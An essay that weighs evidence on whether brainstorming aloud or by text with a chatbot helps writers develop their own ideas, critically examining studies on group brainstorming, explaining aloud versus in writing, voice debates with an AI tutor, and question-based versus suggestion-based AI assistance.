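Questions can also show a writer that she was vague without knowing it. She knew which radios she meant, but she may not know what she means by "guilt". If asked whether people feel guilty towards the radio or towards the man who mended it, she may find that she had never separated the two. The blogger Waldek Mastykarz uses chatbots mainly for this. He gives the model a half-baked thought and tells it to "grill me", one question at a time. It picks up vagueness he has missed, and when it misunderstands him, he has to work out what he meant in order to correct it.

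Finally, a writer can try out a bad idea on a chatbot. Mastykarz points out that if he could consult a brilliant thinker, he would prepare first to avoid wasting the person's time, and he would never bring up many of his ideas. He can show a chatbot an idea "ridiculously early" and drop it ten minutes later. His point is about other people's time, but embarrassment must also stop writers from sharing ideas, since most have kept quiet about one because it might sound stupid.

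### Why groups do badly

Research on group brainstorming can help show how much that last advantage is worth. Osborn promised that people would think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. In 1958 the psychologists Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block tested this by giving people twelve minutes to brainstorm, either in groups of four or alone. They then pooled the lists of four people who had worked alone to form the output of a "nominal" group, counting duplicates once. The nominal groups had nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones.

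Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, listed 22 experiments comparing people who brainstormed together with people who worked apart. Those working apart produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, all of which used pairs, found no difference. That is mildly encouraging for a writer and a chatbot, who are also a pair, though another experiment with pairs found a loss. A later meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991) also found greater losses in larger groups.

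Psychologists have blamed production blocking, evaluation apprehension and free riding. Production blocking happens because only one person can speak at a time. People waiting for a turn may forget an idea or decide it wasn't worth saying, and listening to the others interrupts their own thinking. A shortage of time isn't the problem, since groups usually run out of ideas before the session ends. Evaluation apprehension, or fear of judgement, makes people hold back odd ideas despite the rule against criticism. Free riding means that people make less effort because nobody will know who contributed what, or because somebody else will probably think of the same idea anyway.

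Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to separate these causes. In one, 48 schoolboys in Tübingen suggested ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Boys who expected to be assessed individually, and so had no reason to free ride, produced more ideas, but groups still did much worse than boys working alone. In a second experiment, fear of judgement lowered the output of people working alone, but a third gave little evidence that this fear explained the difference between groups and individuals. When Diehl and Stroebe manipulated blocking directly, it accounted for most of the loss. A master's thesis, *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking* (1992), found similar results in 171 psychology students. Those who faced less blocking produced more ideas, and the prospect of outside evaluation did not significantly reduce the number.

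Embarrassment isn't the main problem with brainstorming meetings, so freedom from it probably helps writers less than one might expect. That freedom may matter more to a shy writer, or to one whose only alternative is a sarcastic editor.

A chatbot reduces blocking because a writer who types or dictates never has to wait for a colleague to finish. But it can bring some of the blocking back if it answers two lines with six paragraphs, since the writer may lose her next thought while reading them. A spoken reply that comes too soon can have the same effect. The chatbot can avoid most of this by replying with short questions.

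Free riding may well get worse with a chatbot. Diehl and Stroebe describe an experiment by Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty in which people wrote down uses for an object and dropped them anonymously into a box. They wrote fewer when they believed that the others had the same object than when they believed that everyone had a different one. In another experiment, by Patrick Collaros and Lynn Anderson, people who thought that everyone else in the group was an experienced brainstormer had the fewest ideas and felt the most inhibited. A chatbot that can list fifty angles on request is like a very experienced group member, and a writer may reasonably see little point in thinking of another angle. If the chatbot only asks questions, she has to come up with the ideas herself.

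Hearing other people's ideas also narrows people's own thinking, according to research that Fradera (2011) reports in *Stuck on your ideas*. Typing to a chatbot does not prevent this fixation if the chatbot is offering ideas. However, *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* describes a theory that other people's ideas can stimulate one's own once blocking is removed, as it is when people exchange ideas by computer.

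A bigger problem with using this research to defend chatbots is that the people who outperformed the groups worked alone. A writer with a notebook also avoids interruption and ridicule, and she has to do the work herself. Stroebe and Diehl concluded in a later review that even the best remedies for blocking had only brought groups up to the level of people working alone. These experiments give a writer a reason to prefer a chatbot to a meeting, but the case for preferring it to a notebook depends on the evidence about explaining and on the value of a good question. Most of the experiments also measured success by the number of ideas, with mixed results for quality, which makes them less relevant to a writer trying to clarify a single idea.

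### What writers report

Stroebe and Diehl also explain why people still believe in group brainstorming after decades of bad results, a belief they call an "illusion of group effectivity". People can be sincerely wrong about whether talking gave them ideas, so writers' praise for their chatbots calls for some caution.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about concentration, gave a lukewarm account in the *New Yorker* in October 2024 of developing an article in conversation with ChatGPT. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he says it felt as though he were "excavating an essay instead of crafting one". He got research ideas and some mediocre paragraphs, but saved no time. Still, it was more fun than working in silence, and the hardest moments took less effort. Another extract, in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024), compares ordinary writing to the spikes of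 an electrocardiogram and writing with ChatGPT to a smooth wave.

Despite the word "excavating", Newport's account only weakly supports the view that talking draws out a writer's own thoughts, because much of what he dug up came from ChatGPT. The students he interviewed offer better support. According to an extract in Conffab's *What Kind of Writer Is ChatGPT?* (2024), they used it as a sounding board, and one called it a "good conversation partner". The models have improved enormously since then, so his complaint about the paragraphs is out of date, but his remark about effort may still apply. Someone who can't face a blank page will welcome steadier effort, but if Newport did his thinking during the spikes of effort, he lost some of it when they were smoothed out.

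In *Writing has so much to give, so much to teach*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan describes a conversation with Claude 3.5 as "part of the pre-writing process", in which he struggles to articulate what he tacitly understands. He was stuck on a book about enjoying writing and had given Claude about 60,000 words of notes and drafts. He wanted only to talk with it and wouldn't use any prose it wrote for him.

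Carrigan published the exchange, and the best parts are his. He realises, for instance, that he has written something too theoretical for a guidebook and not theoretical enough for theorists. Claude mostly tells him that this tension is productive and that his approach is valuable, which doesn't help him much. He notices that it is giving him a condensed version of his own notes. Near the end he asks for a statement that doesn't come from him or his notes, and Claude declines and restates his theme. On Kleist's theory this need not matter, because Kleist's sister didn't contribute much either, though she didn't tell him he was right. Carrigan thinks creative work happens when a writer stays with a difficulty, and he worries that a model offers an immediate way out.

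### Whether any outward form will do

The most general argument for talking to a chatbot appears in The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, an essay by the science writer Tim Requarth. He doesn't fully accept it himself. It runs like this:

1. Writing helps people think because it forces a vague idea into an outward form that they can inspect, challenge and revise.
2. Talk can do that too. Scientists find holes in their reasoning when they defend it at a lab meeting, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky worked out much of their theory on long walks.
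3. A person who explains an idea to a suitable chatbot is still putting it into an outward form.
4. So the conversation may keep the benefit, even though the medium has changed.

A spoken sentence is harder to inspect than a written one because it has gone by the time its author might have doubted it. Fluent talkers can therefore persuade people with a bad argument, as Kleist's own examples show. He retells La Fontaine's fable in which a plague strikes the animals and the lion asks the worst sinner to die for the rest. The lion admits to having eaten sheep and even a shepherd. The fox begins to excuse him without knowing how his sentence will end, works it out as he talks, and concludes that the guiltiest animal is the ass, who eats grass. The others tear the ass to pieces. Kleist admires how the fox's thought takes shape as he speaks, but the fox's conclusion is a convenient lie.

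Defenders of talking have a good answer to this, which is that talking can start a thought without finishing it. The writer can reread the transcript and still has the essay to write. Mastykarz, for example, keeps the whole conversation, including false starts, as a record of his thinking, and treats the article as a separate job with a reader in mind.

The answer is less convincing when she rereads the chatbot's summary of her rambling instead of the rambling itself. Mastykarz warns that models turn messy thoughts into "suspiciously coherent arguments". The summary closes gaps she might have noticed in the original and orders her thoughts for her.

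Chi and colleagues give a reason to take this view seriously. They describe a pupil who had read about blood clots and explained correctly that platelets form a scab over a cut. Asked for his own theory, he said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. Reading the complete, correct account had not changed his old belief. They conclude that small, partial explanations change people's minds more easily, because each one can conflict with something they already believe. By that reasoning, a writer will get more from answering ten questions, however awkwardly, than from agreeing with a polished summary.

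She could protect herself, as Fourie advises, by writing her own version first. She would then notice if the summary left out her father's watch. Requarth mentions experiments at Harvard in which people using AI to make decisions relied on it less when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. But they also disliked the designs that worked best, so she may not keep up the habit.

Requarth doubts whether writers can tell when they need such protection. Struggling with a sentence feels the same whether the writer is tired, can't find the word or doesn't know what she thinks. After fifteen years as a professional writer, he still accepts a serviceable paragraph from a model and realises much later that he never worked out his own view. "The writing got done," he says. "The thinking didn't." That is a danger for anyone who relies on drafting to notice what they missed in the conversation.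 Parrott, for instance, uses her ChatGPT project both to brainstorm and to flesh out drafts, so it can also write the sentences that were supposed to test her first thoughts.

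## Whether speaking does the work that writing does

If it doesn't matter how a writer expresses an idea, saying it should do as much good as typing it. Graham and Kleist can't settle this, since each recommends what worked for him. Watching the same people do the same task both ways would help, and two researchers at Columbia Business School have data that come close to that.

### Debates by voice and by keyboard

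In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, Jain and Wang (2026) analysed 957 debates between 203 business students and a chatbot called CAiSEY (Classroom Artificial Intelligence Studio for Engaging You). The students were taking a technology strategy course with 16 case readings. After each reading, they could debate a question about it, such as what Netflix should prioritise in its content strategy. The student picked a side and gave an opening argument, and CAiSEY took the other side and raised objections. Students spoke in 458 of the debates and typed in 499, with the same materials and the same kind of opponent.

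When students spoke, they used about 263 more words, in debates where they averaged 375 words overall. They also repeated themselves more, and their vocabulary was slightly less varied even after Jain and Wang adjusted for length. Yet they seemed to cover a wider range of ideas, scoring 1.4 points higher on a measure called semantic diversity before the adjustment for length and 0.178 points higher after it. Their arguments were no further from the case readings in wording or meaning. Jain and Wang call that distance "content originality", but an argument that is missing from the readings can still be the one that most people would make.

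Jain and Wang think the repetition is useful. Drawing partly on Walter Ong's book *Orality and Literacy*, they suggest that speakers, who can't go back and edit, repeat phrases to keep track of their thoughts while moving on to something new. If so, talking would suit exploring, and typing would suit developing a few ideas. In an article from Columbia Business School, Wang says that speaking to an AI is "way better" for brainstorming, while texting is better for analysis.

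On that advice, the woman with the repair shop should ramble first and type later. But it relies heavily on the semantic diversity score.

### What the score measures

Jain and Wang explain the calculation in an appendix:

1. The software joins up everything the student said in a debate, without CAiSEY's replies, and cuts it into overlapping pieces of 50 words. A new piece starts every 25 words.
2. An embedding model turns each piece into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning.
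3. The software compares every piece with every other and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. With *n* pieces there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.
4. It divides each similarity by the total, so that every pair has a share *p* and the shares add up to 1.
5. The score is the entropy of these shares, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal, and it then equals the logarithm of the number of pairs. A longer text has more pairs, so it has a higher ceiling. The score also depends on how even the similarities are, and it ignores whether they are high or low. Suppose that three students each produce four pieces, which make six pairs:

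| What the student says | Similarities of the six pairs | Score |
|:---|:---|:---|
| The same point four times | 0.9 for all six | 1.79 |
| Four unrelated points | 0.2 for all six | 1.79 |
| Two points, two pieces on each | 0.9 for two, 0.1 for four | 1.29 |

A student who makes the same point four times scores the same as one who makes four different points, and both score higher than a student who makes two different points. Real debates are less extreme, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean a wide range of ideas.

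Jain and Wang give two example debates on the Netflix question. Both students wanted Netflix to license more from other studios. One typed 384 words and scored 4.51, and the other spoke 762 words and scored 5.82. Under the appendix's rules, 384 words divide into 16 pieces, which form 120 pairs, so the highest possible score is 4.79. The 762 words divide into 31 pieces, which form 465 pairs, so the highest possible score is 6.14. These maximums differ by 1.35 and the actual scores by 1.31, so length alone could account for the whole gap.

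Jain and Wang describe the typed debate as three arguments that the student then refined, and the spoken one as a wider set of proposals. The transcripts can also be read the other way, with the typed debate covering the wider range. The student who typed wanted cheaper originals made with rising talent, old favourites such as *Friends*, a surcharge for new films, an end to sports partnerships, and a few flashy series each year. The student who spoke began with slowing subscriber growth, price rises and a saturated market, then spent three answers in a row on using AI in production.

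They know that length is a problem, because the score and the word count had a correlation of 0.94 across all the debates. So they estimated how much the score tends to rise with each extra word, removed that, and compared what remained. The remaining difference, 0.178, could be real. But the ceiling rises quickly for short texts and slowly for long ones, and their correction appears to treat every extra word alike, which wouldn't account for that. Their method may also understate differences. For vocabulary, it gave a gap of 0.042, while putting word count directly into the model gave 0.105.

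In OpenAI's interview *What Changes When Class Prep Talks Back?*, Wang says that voice produced "about 70% more divergent thinking" than text at the same length. The published coefficients don't support this. The adjusted gap is about 4% of the typed Netflix score, and the unadjusted gap, 1.4 points, is about 31% of it. For 1.4 points to be a 70% gain, typed debates would have to average 2.0, less than half the typed Netflix score. The scores are also logarithms, so percentage differences between them mean little.

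### Other limits, and a randomised trial

The students chose whether to speak or type. Since 92% of them did both at some point, Jain and Wang could compare each student with herself and allow for differences between cases. This controls for talkative students preferring to talk, but not for a student choosing voice on days when she has more time or more to say. The voice option also appears in the results as "Walk-and-Talk", so some speakers may have been out walking.

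A longer debate also contains more of CAiSEY's objections, and each can introduce a subject the student wouldn't have thought of. Coca-Cola, for example, came up in the spoken Netflix debate because CAiSEY mentioned it. No group debated without AI, so we can't know what the students would have come up with on their own. Jain and Wang say that breadth isn't quality, and no students wrote an essay afterwards. They also suggest that the medium may be partly responsible when AI seems to make people's ideas alike, but the range of one student's debate can't show how similar different students' ideas are.

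Jain and Wang declare no competing interest, but Wang co-founded the tool they work with, which about 24 institutions now use. This is a reason to want a randomised trial from somebody else, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

In the interview, Wang mentions a field experiment with over 1,000 students. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2026) have since reported what is probably the same experiment, with 759 MBA students, in *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class*. Each student could prepare for two of ten classes, chosen at random, by debating CAiSEY aloud. After a second debate of at least ten minutes, students made about 31% more voluntary contributions in each later class. They spoke up no more than usual in the class they had prepared for.

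That last result doesn't fit well with the idea that talking supplies arguments, because the arguments should have been most useful in the discussion of the same case. The later gain looks more like growing confidence, and students did report feeling slightly more comfortable about speaking up. But the trial only counted contributions, which may have become more varied without becoming more frequent. Nobody typed to CAiSEY, so the trial can't show whether speech works better than text.

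### Explaining aloud and explaining in writing

Psychologists have compared speaking and writing in experiments, though on a different task. Students explain something they have just read, usually to an imaginary classmate, and then take a test on it.

In *Providing Written or Oral Explanations?* (2018), Lachner, Ly and Nückles asked 48 students to explain how combustion engines work, either aloud or in writing. *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?* (Jacob, Lachner and Scheiter, 2021) reports that the speakers gave more elaborate explanations and scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on a comprehension test. That summary may oversimplify the result, because the experiment's subtitle mentions "differential effects" on conceptual learning and on transfer (using what one has learned on new problems), so speaking probably didn't help equally with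 both.

The difficulty of the material seems to matter. In *Learning by explaining orally or in written form?*, Jacob, Lachner and Scheiter (2020) gave 115 students an easy text and a hard one. Explaining aloud and explaining in writing worked equally well for the easy text, but for the hard one, the speakers understood more than the writers. They covered more of the material and used more words like "I" and "you", as though someone were listening.

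The same three researchers ran a follow-up in 2021 in which 137 students read a text about immune research on laboratory mice. One group explained it into a microphone and another in a text editor. A third typed an explanation in an imitation of WhatsApp to "Lisa", who had a profile picture and had sent a message asking for help. A fourth just recalled the text. As in the CAiSEY debates, people who spoke produced more material, mentioning more concepts than the students who typed to Lisa (28.5 on average, against 21.5) and adding more examples of their own. This study also included a test of understanding, and all four groups did about equally well on it.

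Jacob and colleagues also asked the students how well they expected to do. Those who had written in the text editor overestimated their results by 14 percentage points and those who had spoken by 9, a difference small enough to be chance. In the 2020 experiment, the speakers had judged their own understanding more accurately than the writers. This is a problem for the claim that writing shows people what they don't know. Graham could fairly reply that ten minutes of typing without rereading isn't what he means by writing, but that would imply that much of the benefit of writing comes from rereading.

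Across the whole literature, students understand more after explaining aloud than after explaining in writing. *Learning by writing explanations* (Lachner, Jacob and Hoogerheide, 2021) combined 18 experiments that compared explaining with restudying, recalling or a similar control. Explaining aloud improved students' grasp of the concepts by about a third of a standard deviation (0.34), while explaining in writing made no detectable difference (−0.07). Only six of the 23 comparisons involved writing, and speech and writing did not differ reliably on transfer. The 2021 experiment is compatible with these figures, because a study with groups of about 34 people would fail to detect an effect of this size more often than not.

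A more recent preprint, *Explaining Out Loud*, supports the same conclusion. After a 25-minute lecture, some of its 156 German pupils explained the content aloud and others in writing. The speakers understood it better a day and a week later, apparently because they did more with the material as they explained it.

The advantage of speech has two common explanations. One is that writing uses up attention the student needs for the subject, and the other is that a writer has less sense of somebody listening. The "Lisa" experiment doesn't support the second explanation, at least if a profile picture and a message are enough to create a listener. An experiment by Lachner, Jacob and Hoogerheide bears on the first. In it, 50 students each explained some topics in writing for themselves and others for an imaginary student. They scored 62% on transfer questions about the topics they had explained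 to themselves and 47% on questions about the others. There was no such difference in another experiment, with 147 students who knew little about the subject.

If the result with the 50 students holds up, the problem may be writing for a reader too early. That would fit McEnerney's distinction between writing to think and writing for readers. It would also mean that our writer should compare talking with private notes, because comparing it with a first draft would be unfair.

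In a meta-analysis of 39 studies (Kobayashi, 2024), students benefited from teaching what they had studied if they had known beforehand that they would have to teach it (effect size 0.48), but not if they hadn't (−0.02). This held whether or not they taught in writing. People presumably study differently when they know they will have to explain the material, so preparation before a conversation may matter more than whether the writer speaks or types.

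All these students had a text or a lecture to explain, and the tests had right answers. The woman with the repair shop has to work out what she thinks, and her answer can't be marked right or wrong. Still, the experiments undermine one version of the view that thinking happens in the writing, namely that typing sentences is a uniquely good way to make sense of something. If that were true, writers should have done better than speakers somewhere in this literature, and on the whole they haven't.

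### Speaking about a draft

Dictation makes the comparison harder to interpret because it leaves a person with a page, as writing does, but one composed at the speed of speech rather than slowly. The page is also messy. The transcript of the spoken Netflix debate, for instance, has "boxy matches", presumably for "boxing matches".

The case for speech is that it leaves more attention free than writing does. *Voice Interaction With Conversational AI Could Facilitate Thoughtful Reflection and Substantive Revision* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites 1994 work by Béatrice Bourdin and Michel Fayol suggesting that writing is more demanding than speaking. It also cites a 1991 experiment by Barbara Chalfonte, Robert Fish and Robert Kraut in which co-authors commented on each other's work. Those who recorded spoken comments paid more attention to large issues than those who wrote notes, and corrected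 themselves more while commenting.

Speaking probably saves the most effort for people who find writing hard. In the interview with OpenAI, Wang said the students who most liked CAiSEY often included people who spoke English as a second language and people with dyslexia or dysgraphia, which make reading, spelling or handwriting difficult. Fourie's second-language researcher might think better aloud, or she might be just as slow in spoken English and do best to ramble in her first language.

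Kim and colleagues proposed an experiment that would test some of this on writers. Each participant would write two rough argumentative essays, then discuss one with a chatbot by typing and the other by speaking. The chatbot would reply in text both times and could not change the draft. Kim and colleagues expected that, when speaking, participants would say more about the thesis, audience and organisation, refine their thoughts more as they went along, and find the task less tiring. Experts would then grade the revised essays. The design suits writers better than the CAiSEY debates do, because it examines how the conversation affects the text. But the conversation starts after the first draft, when the writer has already done much of the thinking in dispute.

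A more recent experiment with designers shows that speaking while an idea is still forming can add details that a sketch leaves out. *CommSketch* (Shi, Quek and colleagues, 2026) had 24 people sketch ideas for toasters with an AI, randomly assigning half to have the AI receive only their sketch and half to have it also receive a transcript of what they said while drawing. Nine of the twelve speakers expressed something about what the toaster should be like to use, such as being easy to carry, compared with two of the twelve who only sketched. One speaker said that if she had left the explaining until afterwards, "I might not even remember all the details".

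The speakers also felt that the AI understood their intentions better. After Shi and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, there were no statistically significant differences in how well people felt the tool supported their creativity. And since the speakers had an extra channel, it isn't surprising that they expressed more through it. But a writer who talks about a wall of radios as she walks home also says things she would have forgotten by the time she sat down, such as the watch at the jeweller's.

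### Different jobs, and how to find out

Speaking probably does some of what writing does. Both put a vague idea into words, and the experiments on explaining suggest that speech does this at least as well as writing does. Speaking also produces more words in the same time, which helps a writer with nothing on the page. It is still unclear whether it produces a wider range of ideas.

The case for writing is stronger at the next stage, when the writer cuts and reorders her sentences and notices that "guilt" and "memory" would make two different essays. None of the comparisons of speech and writing tested this stage. The evidence is mostly testimony from people like Graham, along with the weak correlation found in Groningen between reorganising a text and feeling that one understands more. The claim is still plausible, because rearranging an argument is very hard without a record of it. A transcript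 would provide that record, but reworking it would more or less be writing.

An experiment to settle this would have to vary the conversation and the drafting separately. Researchers could recruit people who each have a half-formed idea for an essay and ask them to put it in one sentence. A chatbot that offers no ideas would then ask them all the same questions, and they would be randomly assigned to speak or type their answers. Such an assignment is practical. In a trial on another subject, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers assigned people to voice or text conversations with ChatGPT for 28 days. Another group would answer the same questions from a printed sheet, to show whether the chatbot adds anything.

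Half of each group would then write a draft alone, while the other half kept doing what they had been doing for the same amount of time. Everyone would then restate their idea in one sentence and defend it to an interviewer who didn't know how they had prepared. Grading an essay instead would favour the people who had just written one. Readers would count the distinct ideas by hand in equal-length samples of each conversation. Detecting an effect as large as the one for explaining aloud would take about 140 people on each side of a comparison, roughly four times as many as in the "Lisa" experiment.

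If Graham is right, people who drafted should defend their ideas better than people who only talked, however long they talked. If any way of expressing ideas works as well as writing, drafting should make no difference. Wang's advice implies that people who talked before drafting should do better than people who typed before drafting. All three views could be wrong, because a good list of questions on a printed sheet might be all that a writer needs.

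## Whose ideas end up in the text

After brainstorming with a chatbot, a writer may be unsure which of the ideas were hers. The technology blogger M.G. Siegler (2026), in *The Write Stuff*, sees no point in having AI write for him, but he has started talking ideas through with a voice chatbot. He says the chatbot's own contributions matter less than the conversation, which is "drawing ideas out of my brain", and he admits that he sort of uses people in the same way. Yet he also says these conversations have spurred ideas he isn't sure he would have had otherwise. Some of the ideas could have been his already and others prompted by the conversations, but he would probably struggle to tell them apart.

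The woman with the repair shop, who picked guilt from the chatbot's list, raises the same problem. She may have recognised something she already half thought, or she may only have agreed with the suggestion. The two feel similar, so asking her won't show which happened. Researchers have instead varied what the chatbot does and looked at how people's ideas change.

### Questions, suggestions and rewrites

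Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, ran the most direct comparison of elicitation and suggestion. They asked 486 people in Britain to think of a new use for some feature of a car, such as its cameras, sensors or lights. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Each person worked in one of five randomly assigned conditions:

- In question mode, people wrote a first idea. The chatbot asked questions that prompted them to write alternative versions, they chose the best one, and it asked more questions to help them develop it.
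- In suggestion mode, people wrote a first idea and read three suggestions for making it more novel, then three for making it more useful. They revised the idea themselves.
- In model-led mode, people wrote an idea of at most ten words. The model rewrote it in up to forty, and they could edit the result.
- In ordinary chat, people talked to GPT-4.1 however they liked and could paste in what it wrote.
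- The last group had no AI.

Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated every idea from 1 to 7 for originality and for usefulness, and the average of the two ratings was the idea's quality score. A questionnaire measured ownership, also on a scale of 1 to 7. For effort, participants rated how demanding the task had been, out of 100.

For diversity, Maier and colleagues used semantic distance, a number for how different two texts are in meaning. Like Jain and Wang's score, it comes from the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces, and the distance between two lists **a** and **b** is

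distance = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** is one person's idea and **b** is the average of everyone else's ideas in the same condition. The more an idea resembles the others, the closer its distance is to zero. The "change" column below compares each person's first idea with their refined one. Maier and colleagues made this comparison only for the three guided modes.

| Condition | Quality | Diversity | Change, first to refined idea | Ownership | Effort |
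|:---|:---|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| Question mode | 2.96 | 0.379 | +0.07 | 5.71 | 60.0 |
| Suggestion mode | 2.78 | 0.333 | −0.03 | 5.24 | 58.3 |
| Model-led mode | 3.11 | 0.309 | −0.09 | 5.03 | 40.9 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | – | 4.99 | 50.0 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | – | 6.11 | 57.4 |

Only model-led mode and question mode produced reliably better ideas than working alone, by 0.55 and 0.36 standard deviations respectively. The difference between the two could be due to chance. None of the groups did very well, since a 3 on the rating scale means "low".

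The model-led result is difficult to reconcile with the view that good ideas require the person's own effort. When Maier and colleagues examined 20 conversations from each AI condition, they found that 90% of the people in model-led mode had simply accepted the rewrite. People in this mode supplied ten words, did the least work of any group, and got the highest average rating.

People in question mode found the task about as demanding as people with no AI did, but they had better ideas, and they felt more ownership of them than people in model-led mode or ordinary chat. People who worked alone scored 0.4 points higher on ownership than those in question mode, and the published figures suggest that this gap isn't due to chance. Maier and colleagues' claim that question mode preserves ownership therefore holds only in comparison with other uses of AI.

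Ordinary chat is probably closest to how most writers use ChatGPT. Its users came up with ideas as varied as those from question mode, but no better than those of people working alone, and they felt less ownership of their ideas than any other group. Some of the variety may come from irrelevant ideas, which semantic distance can't separate from original ones. Maier and colleagues suspect that people in ordinary chat strayed from the task.

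The changes from first to refined idea are weaker evidence than they seem for the claim that questions open up a person's thinking while suggestions narrow it. The first ideas in model-led mode had a distance of about 0.50, compared with 0.37 in the other two modes, most likely because ten-word ideas have little in common with one another. Much of the later fall in distance may come from the texts getting longer.

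The rise in question mode could also occur without people's ideas becoming more varied. Maier and colleagues measured how far the refined ideas were from the centre of the first ideas, so the score goes up even if everyone moves away from that centre in the same direction. The distance between the refined ideas themselves was 0.379, barely more than the first ideas' 0.37. So the questions moved people away from their first ideas, but there is little sign that they made the ideas more different from one another.

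### What the questions supplied

In question mode, the chatbot contributed material as well as drawing out the participant's ideas. Its instructions, printed in an appendix to Maier and colleagues' paper, were to begin with a sentence or two of "specific knowledge" about the car feature and ask how this might inspire a new version of the idea. It then had to offer an analogy, such as a product from another field that solved a similar problem, and ask the same question. It turned to plain questions only after the participant had chosen a version: who would use the idea, what problem it solved, and what was missing.

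One participant started with the idea of using car cameras for video calls. The chatbot mentioned that such cameras can see in low light and in infrared, and the participant came up with a system for detecting threats and improving personal security. The participant thought of that use, but it is an easy one to think of once someone has mentioned infrared vision. Similarly, a chatbot might tell the woman with the repair shop that lost-property offices have shelves like that wall, and ask what the comparison suggests. She would have to work out the connection herself, but the lost-property office would be the chatbot's idea.

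So question mode drew out people's own ideas but also made mild suggestions. (In one passage, Maier and colleagues write that the model generated the alternative ideas, although the instructions clearly leave that to the participant.) Question mode also had people write more than one idea and choose among them, which the group without AI didn't have to do. Any of these features could explain the better ratings. To find out whether the questions caused them, Maier and colleagues would have needed a group whose chatbot only asked questions, or a group that answered a fixed list of questions on paper.

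The conversations that the researchers examined closely provide some evidence of who did the thinking. In suggestion mode, a quarter of the people added nothing to the AI's suggestions, and another 55% added only details that the AI had already mentioned. In question mode, 60% added substantial details of their own, and the other 40% extended the idea into something partly new. But under the coding scheme, people got credit for material that the AI hadn't supplied, and the chatbot supplied less in question mode, so almost anything a person wrote in answer to a question would count as their own. That may be fair, but it means the difference between the modes partly reflects how the scheme defined a person's own contribution.

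Maier and colleagues suggest that a person can do little with a fully worked-out suggestion except accept or reject it, whereas a question or a half-explained analogy leaves room for interpretation. This is a reasonable guess, and it fits the repair shop example. "People pay for repairs to stop feeling guilty" is already a thesis, so she can only agree, disagree or add an example. To answer "Why do you think he never collected it?", she has to come up with an idea herself.

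### The same comparison with student products

In a second experiment, 640 people thought of products for university students that would sell for under £40, and 320 students rated the results. Everyone's first idea was limited to fifteen words, which removed one of the problems with the first experiment. Maier and colleagues also added a sixth condition, in which the model offered three complete ideas, the participant picked one, and the model then offered two further versions to choose from.

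The results for quality held up. Compared with working alone, question mode improved the ideas by 0.49 standard deviations, rewriting by 0.50, and picking by 0.39. Suggestion mode (0.04) and ordinary chat (−0.08) again made no reliable difference. People also felt more ownership with question mode than with rewriting (by 0.49), ordinary chat (1.00) or picking (1.33).

The diversity results did not replicate. Question mode still produced more varied ideas than rewriting, but this time clearly less varied ones than ordinary chat, by 0.48 standard deviations. Suggestion mode, which had seemed to narrow people's ideas in the first experiment, now produced more variety than rewriting or picking, and evidently more than question mode. Maier and colleagues think suggestions inspire people more when the task is to find a real need, as with products. That may be right, but nobody predicted it, and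 a writer can't tell in advance which of the two tasks her essay resembles.

The new condition allows a comparison that Maier and colleagues don't dwell on. People in suggestion mode and people in picking mode both read three worked-out ideas from the model. The suggestion group then had to revise their own idea in a text box, while the picking group adopted one of the model's ideas and could edit it. The suggestion group felt far more ownership (by 1.05 standard deviations), and their ideas were more varied. (One check in the appendix reports the ownership results for the two groups in reverse, but people's answers about who had done the thinking fit the main analysis.) Yet only the picking group had better ideas than people working alone. Putting an idea into one's own words may therefore increase the feeling of ownership without improving the idea.

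Raters may also have been responding to the prose. The published examples from question mode are smooth and complete, with phrases like "a sophisticated and efficient self-maintenance system", while those from suggestion mode include a "hammaock" made of "waterroof" fabric. The software seems to have tidied up the answers in question mode. If so, the model worded the ideas in every condition that beat working alone, while people in the other conditions worded their own, apart from anything they pasted in from ordinary chat. Raters in the car experiment were told to ignore the writing style, but that is hard to do when one idea is a clear sentence and another is full of typos.

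In the second experiment, participants rated who had done the creative thinking on a scale from 0 (all human) to 100 (all AI). Those whose few words the model had rewritten gave an average of 40, almost exactly the same as those who had read suggestions and revised the text themselves. The first group gave themselves more than half the credit, apparently because the starting point was theirs. The woman might feel the same if she typed "wall of uncollected radios, something about memory" and got back a paragraph.

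### Who goes first

Everyone in the guided modes wrote down an idea before the chatbot replied, so these experiments can't show what happens when the chatbot offers ideas first. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested that in *Timing Matters* with 60 people and GPT-4. They gave each person a claim, either that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of some illnesses or that urine doesn't soothe a jellyfish sting, and asked for as many supporting ideas as possible. Half the participants could use the AI from the start, and the rest only after saving at least three ideas of their own.

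| Measure | AI first | Own ideas first |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Overlap with the AI's ideas | 0.899 | 0.648 |
| Ownership (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.99 |
| Feeling of being in charge (1–7) | 3.42 | 4.40 |
| Credit to oneself (1–7) | 3.37 | 4.27 |
| Credit to the AI (1–7) | 5.37 | 4.23 |
| Number of ideas | 3.9 | 5.6 |

The difference in overlap is large, at 0.75 standard deviations. The differences in ownership, control and credit are also unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in the number of ideas could be. Going first gave people ideas that were less like the AI's and felt more like their own, but it didn't detectably make each person's ideas more varied.

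Some of the difference in overlap follows from the design. People who went first wrote at least three ideas before they had seen anything from the AI, and they ended with between five and six on average. More than half of what they submitted may have come before the AI could influence it. The score also has an odd feature. As Qin and colleagues describe the calculation, they compared each of a person's ideas with all *k* suggestions the AI had given that person, which yields similarities *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, and combined them as

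√(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²)

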